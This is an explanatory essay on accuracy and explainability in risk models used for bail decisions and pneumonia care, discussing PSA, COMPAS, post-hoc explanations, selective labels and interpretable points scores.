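# Accuracy and explainability in predictive models used by judges and doctors

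## What does a risk model tell a judge or a doctor, and what counts as explaining it?

A risk model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely some event is. Criminal courts in the United States use such models when deciding what to do with people awaiting trial, and hospitals use them to estimate how ill a patient will become. To build a model, researchers collect thousands of records of past cases with known outcomes and look for the combination of facts that best separates, for example, defendants who missed court from those who came.

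At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and under what conditions. A model can estimate the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss a hearing or be arrested again. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an organisation that helps courts adopt this widely used model, lists other factors for the judge to consider: the strength of the evidence, family ties, work, housing, mental health and the arguments of both sides. Past cases can show that three in ten similar defendants missed a hearing, but the judge has to decide whether that risk is high enough to jail someone who has not been convicted.

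Doctors face a comparable choice with pneumonia, a lung infection that most patients recover from at home but that kills some. A model can use age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate a patient's chance of dying. The doctor decides whether to admit the patient, and may know things the model lacks, such as whether the patient can keep tablets down or has anyone at home who would notice if they got worse. The risk of death also doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit from admission. A patient who is dying of another disease may gain nothing from it, while one at moderate risk may gain a great deal.

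### Reading a model's estimates

The eight defendants below are invented, and so is the model that produced the estimates.

| Defendant | Age | Missed court dates, past two years | Estimated chance of missing court | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 52 | 0 | 10% | appeared |
| B | 45 | 0 | 20% | missed |
| C | 38 | 0 | 30% | appeared |
| D | 27 | 0 | 40% | appeared |
| E | 41 | 1 | 60% | missed |
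| F | 33 | 1 | 70% | missed |
| G | 23 | 1 | 80% | appeared |
| H | 20 | 2 | 90% | missed |

A feature is a recorded fact that the model takes as input. This model has two features, age and missed court dates. If age is one axis of a graph and missed dates the other, each case is a point on the graph, and the space of all possible points is the feature space. A model with nine features has a nine-dimensional feature space, which works the same way but can't be drawn. A region is a part of the feature space defined by conditions on the features. For example, "under 25 with at least one missed court date" is a region that contains G and H.

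Accuracy is how well the predictions match what happens. To measure it here, we first turn each percentage into a yes or a no. With a cut-off at 50%, the model predicts that E, F, G and H will miss court and the others will appear. It is wrong about B and G and right about the other six, so its accuracy is 75%. In the region that holds G and H, it is right about one of two. Two cases are too few to show that the model does worse there, but a single overall figure can hide a part of the feature space where it does.

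A second measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), needs no cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each with one defendant who missed court and one who appeared, in which the one who missed court has the higher estimate. That is the case in eleven of the table's sixteen pairs, so the AUC is 11/16, or 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Calibration is how closely the estimated percentages match actual outcomes. If a model is calibrated, about a quarter of the people with estimates of around 25% miss court. Here the estimates for A to D average 25%, and one of the four missed; those for E to H average 75%, and three of the four missed. Halving every estimate would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a judge who read defendant H's new estimate of 45% as a real probability would be badly misled. With the cut-off still at 50%, the model would also predict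 that everyone appears, and its accuracy would fall to four in eight.

### A published score and a secret one

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is among the simplest risk models in use. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed it from roughly 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as having adopted it statewide. Its nine features cover age, the current charge, past convictions and sentences, and past failures to appear. It uses them to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

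Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes the points for each score. The score for missing court gives one point for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, two for a single missed court date in the past two years (four for two or more), and one for any older missed date. Suppose a 22-year-old is arrested for theft, with another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a minor offence and one missed hearing last year. This defendant gets four points, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6. The new-arrest score uses different weights, giving three points for the pending charge, two for being under 23, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing. The total of seven converts to a 5. The same defendant gets two points for violence, below the four needed for a flag.

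One item in the violence score is an interaction, meaning one feature's effect depends on the value of another. A current violent charge adds two points, plus a third if the person is 20 or younger, which is the only way age affects the score.

A defence lawyer could redo these calculations by hand. Courts may not, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits manual scoring to avoid human error. It also requires courts to print the nine answers beside the three results. Deciding what to count is harder than the arithmetic, and the same organisation's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) devotes pages to questions such as what qualifies as a missed court date. A missed date counts only if the court took some action, such as issuing a warrant, and the person was not in jail at the time. Staff may use only official records, and nothing that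 the defendant tells them.

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) checked the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) against 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. Of the defendants with the lowest score for missing court, 90.0% appeared, compared with 63.3% of those who scored 4 and 48.5% of those who scored 6, the highest score. The AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new criminal activity and only 0.584 for the violence flag. Among defendants with the flag, 87.3% had no new violent offence on record before their case ended, against 95.3% of those without it. Flagged defendants did have a higher rate of recorded violence, but a judge who took the flag to mean "this person will be violent" would usually be wrong.

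The PSA produces scores but makes no recommendations. Each locality matches scores to conditions such as supervision in its own table, which *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, calls a Release Conditions Matrix. Because these tables differ, two people with the same scores can face different conditions in different places, as Severson and colleagues point out.

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells COMPAS to courts, prisons and probation services, mainly to predict whether a person will offend again. According to *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a profile from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, the assessment has 137 items, includes an interview and takes an hour to complete. The questions range from past arrests to how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

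COMPAS gives a risk score from 1 to 10, which is easy to misread. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (Northpointe, 2012) explains that the score is a rank within a comparison group of offenders. Someone with a 4 looks riskier than 30% of that group and less risky than 60%. If the group were very violent, a low rank would not mean a low risk. The score is therefore not a probability, and one cannot judge the model's calibration directly from it.

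The guide also gives the form of the score for violent reoffending:

violent risk = (w × history of violence) + (w × education and work problems) + (w × history of noncompliance) − (w × age) − (w × age at first arrest)

Each w is a weight, and the weights may all differ, but the guide prints only the letter and not the values. It gives an example that shows how much the weights matter. A man of 51, first arrested at 33, has enough arrests for assault and other violence to put him in the top tenth for violent history. His violent risk score is only 3, because his age lowers it. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten, and tells them to record an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

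The number of inputs to COMPAS depends on what one counts. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts more than 130 and estimates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a journal article that had counted 137 inputs, objects that most of the items measure needs, such as help with work, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". The company's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* lists 28 items behind the violence score and 25 behind the general one. The software first combines these items into a few subscales. At Rudin's error rate, about a quarter of violence scores would still be based on at least one mistyped item.

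### Two kinds of black box

Rudin uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for one its owner keeps secret. It helps to distinguish the two because they have different remedies.

A neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of small calculations, is a black box because it is so complex. So is a model that takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. Even if the owner of either model published every number inside it, a judge who read them all would not know why it gave one defendant a risk of 80%.

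COMPAS is a secret model, and its pretrial scale is the clearest example because it is so simple. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes a weighted sum of eight features, including pending charges, missed court dates, drug history and employment. The company names all eight publicly but gives the weights only to licensed users and "stakeholders". Anyone with the weights could compute the score. A proprietary model need not be secret. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* lists the PSA as proprietary, although anyone may look up its points.

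Outsiders cannot check a company's description of a secret formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from the records of Broward County, Florida. The published formula implies that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. In their reconstruction of the general score, each year lowers it by 0.056 up to the age of about 33 and by 0.021 after 50. They offer this as a conjecture, since only Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could confirm it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, note that Northpointe has published guidelines for COMPAS but never the full model, and that one defendant challenged this secrecy before the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

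### Models that explain themselves, and explanations added later

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each prediction. The PSA is interpretable because the 22-year-old's four points fully explain the score of 4. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists three families that researchers generally accept as interpretable: decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions; lists of if-then rules; and linear models, which add up weighted features. Additive models are similar to linear models but replace each fixed weight with a curve, so that age, for instance, can matter more among the young. They may also include curves for pairs of features.

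A model's form alone doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, since nobody can follow a decision tree with a thousand branches. Researchers usually measure simplicity by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues found no work that had tested how long people need to understand an explanation. Rudin doubts that any single definition of interpretability could work for every field.

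A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's behaviour, produced by a separate method after training, while the black box stays in use. Often the account is a surrogate, a simple model trained to copy the black box's predictions. Suppose the model behind the table of eight defendants were secret. An analyst who saw only its yes-or-no predictions might offer this surrogate: "the model predicts a missed hearing for anyone who has missed one in the past two years." This rule matches the model's predictions for all eight people, so its fidelity, the share of cases on which surrogate and black box agree, is 100%. But it leaves out age and does not distinguish E's 60% from H's 90%.

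Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the whole model, as that one-line rule tries to do. A local explanation accounts for the prediction in a single case. A regional explanation falls between the two and describes how the model behaves within one region of feature space. For example, a doctor could use the explanation "for patients over 80, blood pressure hardly changes the estimate" for any patient in that age group.

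The two best-known post-hoc methods are local. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one case and runs the black box on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily, and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between the prediction for one case and the model's average prediction, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The eight estimates in the table average 50% and H's is 90%, so SHAP would divide 40 percentage points between H's age and missed court dates.

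### Two trade-offs

People who say that accuracy and explainability conflict may mean either of two things. The first is that a simpler model is less accurate. A court choosing between a points score and a neural network wants to know how many more correct predictions, if any, the network would make. The answer depends on the data. Rudin reports, for example, that COMPAS predicts no better than three short rules about age and past crimes.

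The other trade-off arises only when someone has already chosen a black box and wants an explanation of it. A short explanation leaves things out and will sometimes disagree with the model, while a fuller one agrees more often but takes longer to read. Rudin argues that a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the black box, can never have perfect fidelity to a truly complex model, because if it did, nobody would need the original. Guidotti and colleagues describe fidelity as a measure that treats the black box as an oracle, so it is calculated from the model's predictions without considering what happens to the patient or defendant.

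A surrogate can have high fidelity to a black box and still be inaccurate. Suppose a hospital's black box predicts which pneumonia patients will get worse within a week, and it is right about 60 of 100 patients, which is poor. An analyst writes a two-line surrogate that agrees with the black box on 95 of them. Its fidelity is 95%, which a doctor could easily take for a sign of quality. But the surrogate makes the same errors as the black box on those 95 patients, and exactly one of the two is right about each of the other five, so the surrogate is right about 55 to 65 patients in total. If it agreed with the black box on all 100, it would be right about exactly 60.

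## Why would a judge or doctor need to know how a model behaves for one kind of case?

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Leskovec, 2017) argues that judges and doctors need to understand how a model behaves for different kinds of cases in order to decide when and how much to rely on it, detect its biases, and work out how to improve it. A general description of the model may leave out the features a doctor cares about. For instance, a doctor might want to know how the model treats patients over 50 compared with patients under 30.

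The same four computer scientists repeat the argument two years later in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019). They imagine a doctor who has a model that diagnoses depression and asks how its predictions vary with exercise and smoking. Both papers then propose a method for summarising a black box as rules for each region. The researchers test the method in experiments but take the argument for granted.

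### What an average hides

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will get worse, and checks it against 1,000 past patients. For 900 of them, the model is right 95% of the time, or 855 times. The other 100 patients are over 80 and have kidney disease, and the model is right about only 60 of them. That is 915 correct predictions in 1,000, so the hospital reports an accuracy of 91.5%. A doctor treating an 84-year-old with kidney disease cannot tell from this figure that the accuracy for such patients is 60%.

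The average also makes it hard to choose between models. Another model that was correct for 91% of patients in both groups would look slightly worse overall. It would make 9 errors instead of 40 among the elderly kidney patients, and 81 instead of 45 among everyone else. A hospital that mainly treats elderly kidney patients should prefer this model.

The "only if" in the argument is too strong, because a table of error rates for each kind of case would expose the weak spot without any explanation of the model. Anyone who has the predictions and the outcomes can compile one, even for a secret model such as COMPAS. The table is more useful than an account of the model's workings for deciding how far to rely on the model. A doctor could read every weight in a formula and still not know that it is wrong about four in ten elderly kidney patients.

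Somebody has to choose the rows of the table, though. In a set of pneumonia records that Caruana later analysed, each patient had 46 features, which can form 1,035 pairs. Even if every feature had only two values, a table for all the pairs would have 4,140 rows, and a table for all sets of three would have more than 120,000. Some of those rows would look bad by chance, especially those with few patients. If a model is right about 60 of 100 patients, its true accuracy for such patients probably lies between 50% and 70%, but if it is right about 6 of 10, the range is roughly 26% to 88%. Knowing something about how the model works helps in choosing which groups to check. For example, if it has no feature for kidney function, kidney patients are an obvious choice.

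An error rate also doesn't show what causes the errors. The hospital may have entered some kidney results in the wrong units, which it could fix. Or the illness of very old kidney patients may be so erratic that no model could predict it from these features. The first explanation is much more likely if the model's estimated risk falls as kidney function gets worse, but someone has to look at that relationship to know whether it does.

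A third problem is that the table compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which depend partly on what doctors and judges did. More data and more work would ease the first two problems but not this one.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the 1990s a project based largely at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 or 1988. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers built the models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. The features included age, other illnesses such as asthma, and the results of physical examinations, blood tests and chest X-rays.

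Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure of success. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes work on the same project with a program that produces if-then rules. The most accurate set of rules classified about 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it did so by labeling almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. Another set classified only 44.6% correctly but came much closer to what the doctors wanted, because it labeled about a third of patients low risk and 99% of those survived.

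Cooper and colleagues therefore used each of the eight models to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, and counted how many of them had died. When each model was used to select about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. On this evidence, a hospital might have used any of the eight.

The 1997 paper mentions asthma only as one of the features. Caruana, who had worked on the project, gives more detail with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The rule-learning program had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017),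 in slides for a talk, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A doctor who followed the rule and sent asthma patients home would deny them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Error rates would not have revealed this. Suppose 500 of the test patients had asthma, all of them received intensive care, and 25 died. A model that put their average risk at 5% would match the records exactly, and a table of errors by patient group would show that it worked well for asthma patients. Suppose also that 100 of the 500 would have died if they had been treated at home. The records don't include that outcome, so comparing the model's predictions with them can't reveal the higher risk. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not help either, because doctors there treat new asthma patients the same way.

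Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their work assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had no records of patients treated at home, and they ruled out a trial that would send patients home at random because some would be severely ill.

A later study from the project did include patients treated at home, but it still needed a similar assumption. Cooper and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, tested a neural network on 686 patients. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of them, and five of these (1.3%) died, had a severe complication or needed intensive care. Doctors had sent only 280 patients home, so at least 114 of the 394 had been in hospital. The researchers had to assume that those patients would have done as well at home. They argue that this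 assumption is more plausible when a model recommends home treatment only for patients at very low risk. That is fair for mild cases, but this limit would not have protected the asthma patients, whose risk looked low because of their treatment.

The researchers caught the asthma rule because they could read it, though this must have taken a while, since the rule sets in the 1997 study had 204 rules on average. They could not read the neural networks, which Caruana and colleagues describe as the project's most accurate models, and they assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as leaving asthma out of the features, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network could rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. The researchers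 chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, instead. It had the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Their worry was reasonable. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the same 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care, and recommend investigating this before anyone edits the model. Caruana (2022) adds a history of heart disease to the list in later slides.

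The story shows that someone with medical knowledge has to examine how a model uses its features, a slightly narrower point than the case against black boxes it is often used to support. Reading the rule was not enough to catch the error, because the reader also had to know that asthma is dangerous. If the same error had involved an obscure blood test, readers might well have missed it. An analyst could also look for the error in a black box by taking the records of a hundred patients without asthma, changing "no" to "yes", and seeing whether the estimated risk falls. The advantage of a readable model is that people can notice the pattern without first thinking to ask about asthma.

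Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs a different model. The insurer and the doctor would get the same accuracy figure for the unrepaired model, since it is calculated from the same records.

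### Improving the model

The same pneumonia data support the claim that understanding a model helps people improve it. By looking at their additive model's curve for heart rate, Caruana and colleagues found a problem in the data that an accuracy figure would not have revealed. The curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that covers nearly all healthy adults, and no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The database used 0 for both normal and missing values, and 91% of patients had a 0.

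Rudin describes a similar experience with a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. These are researchers' accounts of their own projects, with no comparison group that worked without readable models, but the mechanism is plausible. However, it helps developers. A doctor using the model won't refit it, so this part of the argument doesn't show that the doctor needs an explanation.

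### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

The pneumonia records contained an outcome for every patient, but court records can't show whether a jailed defendant would have skipped a hearing if released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem (a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says that earlier bail decisions "censor the outcomes" that risk assessments are supposed to predict.

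This matters more in some regions than in others. In the invented figures below, judges released most defendants of one kind and very few of the other.

| Kind of case | Defendants | Released | Missed court | Rate among those released | Possible rate if judges had released all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor theft, no missed dates | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 10% | 9% to 19% |
| Serious violence, earlier missed dates | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.2% to 98.2% |

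The range in the last column runs from the rate if all the jailed defendants would have appeared in court to the rate if all of them would have missed it. For theft the range is narrow enough to be useful. For serious violence we can learn almost nothing from the records, although the observed rate is the same 10%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops the same idea for rare, severe losses. When past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, the data are compatible with a range of risks, but a model will still give a single estimate.

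The 980 violent defendants in jail might not have behaved like the 20 whom judges released, because judges presumably had reasons for releasing those 20. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that release decisions probably depend on private information missing from the data. If judges released the few who had a steady job and a relative in the courtroom, the model will underestimate the risk of the others. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as a change in the question. A developer wants to know how likely a defendant is to miss court, but the model estimates how likely this is for the kind of defendant a judge would release. For some kinds of case, there may be no released defendants at all. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for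 release.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews several of the ways researchers fill part of the gap. One approach uses differences between judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would jail, so researchers can learn from those cases what happens when such people are released. This doesn't work for defendants whom every judge would detain. Another approach takes cases in which judges consistently agree on detention and records the outcome they feared as if it had happened. That may often be right, but a model trained on the judges' shared belief can't be used to find out whether they were wrong.

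The gap can also grow after a court adopts a model. If judges follow its estimates, the model affects who goes free and therefore which outcomes its developers see next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a developer who keeps retraining only on released or accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the correct model. The common difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

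Understanding the model can helpfully show that an estimate for violent defendants merely extends a pattern from people charged with theft, but it does not supply the missing outcomes. The most useful fact for a judge here is how many violent defendants courts have released. A court could print that number beside the score without explaining the model.

Error rates can also fail to reveal bias when the recorded outcomes are themselves biased. Suppose police arrest people from one neighbourhood more often than people from another for the same conduct. A model that predicts arrests will give the first group higher scores and will be accurate about arrests, so a table of error rates by neighbourhood may show nothing wrong. Similarly, *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference in diagnoses between groups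 is real or comes from biased labels. Reading the model would not settle this either. Rudin claims only that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, which seems right. A defence lawyer who sees that a score counts past arrests, which an error table would not show, can argue that it should count only convictions.

### Facts the model never receives

Even a model that predicts well for every kind of case would leave out facts that matter to a decision. Rudin's example is COMPAS, whose prediction of reoffending does not depend on how serious the current crime is. The judge is supposed to combine the two, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already includes the seriousness of the crime will leave it out of the risk estimate. If a model does include it, a judge who adds it again will count it twice.

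Even scores on the same page can take different facts into account. In the Public Safety Assessment, a current violent charge adds points to the violence score but doesn't affect the score for missing court. A judge who raised both scores because the charge was violent would be counting it twice in the violence score but only once in the score for missing court.

Judges often have a good deal of information that a model doesn't use. *Triage Score* (2026) reports on a field experiment in Utah in which some judges received the Public Safety Assessment and others did not. Both groups made the first decision about release from written files, with no live hearing, and the files included affidavits giving the grounds for arrest. An affidavit might describe a threat to a witness, for example, which none of the assessment's nine features records. Doctors also have information that models leave out,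 such as what the patient wants, which the pneumonia models of Cooper and colleagues don't take into account.

A plain list of features would prevent most of these mistakes, but the judge still wouldn't know how far to adjust the estimate. Rudin argues that a black box makes this adjustment very difficult. A published points score gives some sense of scale. If one recently missed court date is worth two points, the judge can ask whether the threat matters more or less than that, though the answer is still a guess. Features also overlap with facts outside the data. Patients who live alone tend to be older, so a model that uses age already accounts for some of the risk of living alone, and a doctor who adds the full amount will adjust too far. A doctor who knows the weights can see this problem, but nobody has estimated a weight for the missing fact.

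### Would a warning be enough?

A judge with a long list of hearings, or a doctor in a crowded emergency department, has little time to study a model. One could object that they need only a warning when the model is unreliable, not an account of how it behaves. The software could show a warning whenever a case is of a kind that the model has often got wrong, or for which it has few past outcomes.

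A warning from the software would work well for the elderly kidney patients, and better than an explanation. The hospital knows that the model is right about only 60% of them, and the doctor can take in that number in a few seconds. A warning would also work for the violent defendants, since the court can count how many it has released. In both cases, the records contain the data the software needs to give the warning.

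An automatic warning would have failed for the asthma patients. The records included plenty of them, and the model's estimates matched what had happened to them, so nothing would have triggered the warning. Somebody first had to look at how the model treated asthma and recognise the danger. After that, a warning could have helped, though correcting the model would have been better. Software also cannot warn a judge about facts outside its database, such as a threat that appears only in an affidavit.

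The objection therefore holds when a doctor or judge is making a decision, but not in the months before, when a hospital or court is considering the model and has time to examine it one kind of case at a time. That work needs people with medical or legal knowledge, since a programmer may see nothing odd in a rule about asthma. The doctor or judge who later uses the model needs to know only what it counts, what it leaves out, and where it has done badly or has hardly been tested. Experiments can test whether a fuller explanation at that point would lead to better decisions. If the model is secret, the company that produces the score also supplies the warnings about it, so a defendant who is told that the score is reliable in cases like theirs cannot check.

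## Must a model that people can follow be less accurate?

Courts and hospitals would need explanations and warnings less if their models were simple enough to read. Many people who build models expect simple ones to be less accurate, because they can capture fewer of the patterns in the data. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Its announcement included a chart in which the easiest methods to explain performed worst.

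Rudin calls this belief a myth. She points out that the chart had no data behind it and no scale on either axis. Anyone drawing it from real results would have to choose which methods to include, and comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would hardly be fair. The chart also seems to be based on the assumption that the data stay fixed, though reading a model can lead analysts to correct the data. Rudin thinks academic publishing helps the belief persist. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, which encourages researchers to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

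Her claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because it concerns only structured data, meaning tables whose columns record something meaningful, such as age or number of prior arrests. She writes that complex methods often do no better with such data than a short list of rules or a logistic regression. She accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images, and that some high-stakes problem may need a complete black box, though she had not met one. Because she develops interpretable models and is a co-author of the main court studies below, it matters whether other researchers find the same.

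### Why many models can be nearly as good as the best

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model and ε is a small margin, then

Rashomon set = all models f with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

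For example, if the best model misclassifies 30% of defendants and the margin is two percentage points, the set contains every model that misclassifies 32% or fewer. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She suspects it is often large, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

Noise in the outcomes is one reason to expect this. Suppose that a complex model would be wrong about 5% of defendants and a simple one about 10% if people always behaved as their records suggest. Then suppose that chance reverses 30% of the outcomes: a reliable defendant's car breaks down on the way to court, or an unreliable one gets a lift from a cousin. If e is a model's original error and r is the share of outcomes reversed, its new error is

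e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + e(1 − 2r)

The complex model now gets 32% of defendants wrong, and the simple one 34%. The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to two, so the simple model is now in the Rashomon set. If chance reversed half of the outcomes, every model would be wrong half the time.

The argument gives a reason to look for a simple, accurate model but doesn't prove that one exists for any particular set of records. Noise shrinks a complex model's advantage without removing it, so a large advantage will still show. Models with similar accuracy can also score the same person differently. Two models that are each wrong about 30 of 100 defendants could disagree about as many as 60 of them. A court that picks the more readable model therefore also changes who gets a high score. Rudin sees this choice between models as useful because experts can pick the one that makes most sense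 to them.

### Points scores, rule lists and additive models

Points scores are the oldest of the common interpretable forms. In 1928 Ernest Burgess published one for predicting who would violate parole, with points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. For decades researchers chose the points by judgement, or fitted a logistic regression and rounded its weights. Newer programs search directly for the small whole numbers that predict best. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, used a program called SLIM to produce this score for people leaving prison:

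| Fact about the person | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 2 |
| Any prior arrest for a misdemeanour | 1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The score predicts an arrest within three years for anyone with more than one point. A 45-year-old with six prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets two points, so the score predicts an arrest. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests gets one point, so it predicts no arrest. In data the researchers had set aside for testing, the score predicted an arrest for 76.6% of the people who were later arrested and 44.5% of those who were not.

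A rule list is read from the top, and the first rule that fits the person decides the prediction. Rudin's example comes from a program called CORELS:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
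4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) sets how much an extra rule must reduce errors. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one error per hundred cases. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard huge groups of lists that cannot contain the best one. CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County, Florida, records used in this example.

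The classic programs for building decision trees choose one split at a time and don't reconsider it. Rudin says such methods may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. A wider search, like the one CORELS makes for rule lists, produces sparse trees.

Additive models can follow the data more closely. They usually work in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a probability of 50% and −2 means about 12%. For a pneumonia patient, part of the sum might be

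log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + g(blood pressure) + h(age, blood pressure)

Here f and g are curves, and h is a table of the interaction between the two features. A doctor can see from the curve for age where the risk starts to rise.

The best-known program of this kind is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. It takes one feature, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the feature's curve and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through the features many times. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for age add up to one curve for age. The program then finds the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining error and adds a table for each pair. Ordinary boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost and LightGBM, also correct one another's errors, but each tree can mix many features, so no set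 of simple curves describes the result. Some methods lie between the two and fit a separate additive model within each region of feature space.

### Early evidence from courts and prisons

Zeng and colleagues used data on 33,796 people released from prisons in 15 American states in 1994. They turned each person's record into 48 yes-or-no facts and tried nine methods on six questions, such as whether police would arrest the person again within three years for any crime, or for a drug offence. SLIM could use at most eight of the facts. For predicting arrest for any crime, its AUC was 0.72, and the best black box's was 0.73. The figures were 0.74 and 0.75 for drug offences, and 0.76 and 0.78 for domestic violence.

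The points scores did clearly worse on fatal violence, at 0.62 against 0.70 for boosted trees. Only 0.7% of the people were arrested for such a crime, fewer than 100 in the test records, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Standard decision trees scored 0.50, no better than chance, because they predicted that nobody would commit a fatal offence. A random forest, a black box that averages the predictions of many trees, did the same.

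The way Zeng and colleagues calculated AUC favours the points scores. They built 19 models with each method, from very cautious to very strict, and combined the results. The 0.72 therefore comes from 19 points scores together, while a court would normally adopt only one. A single short score gives many people the same total, so it can't rank those people against each other.

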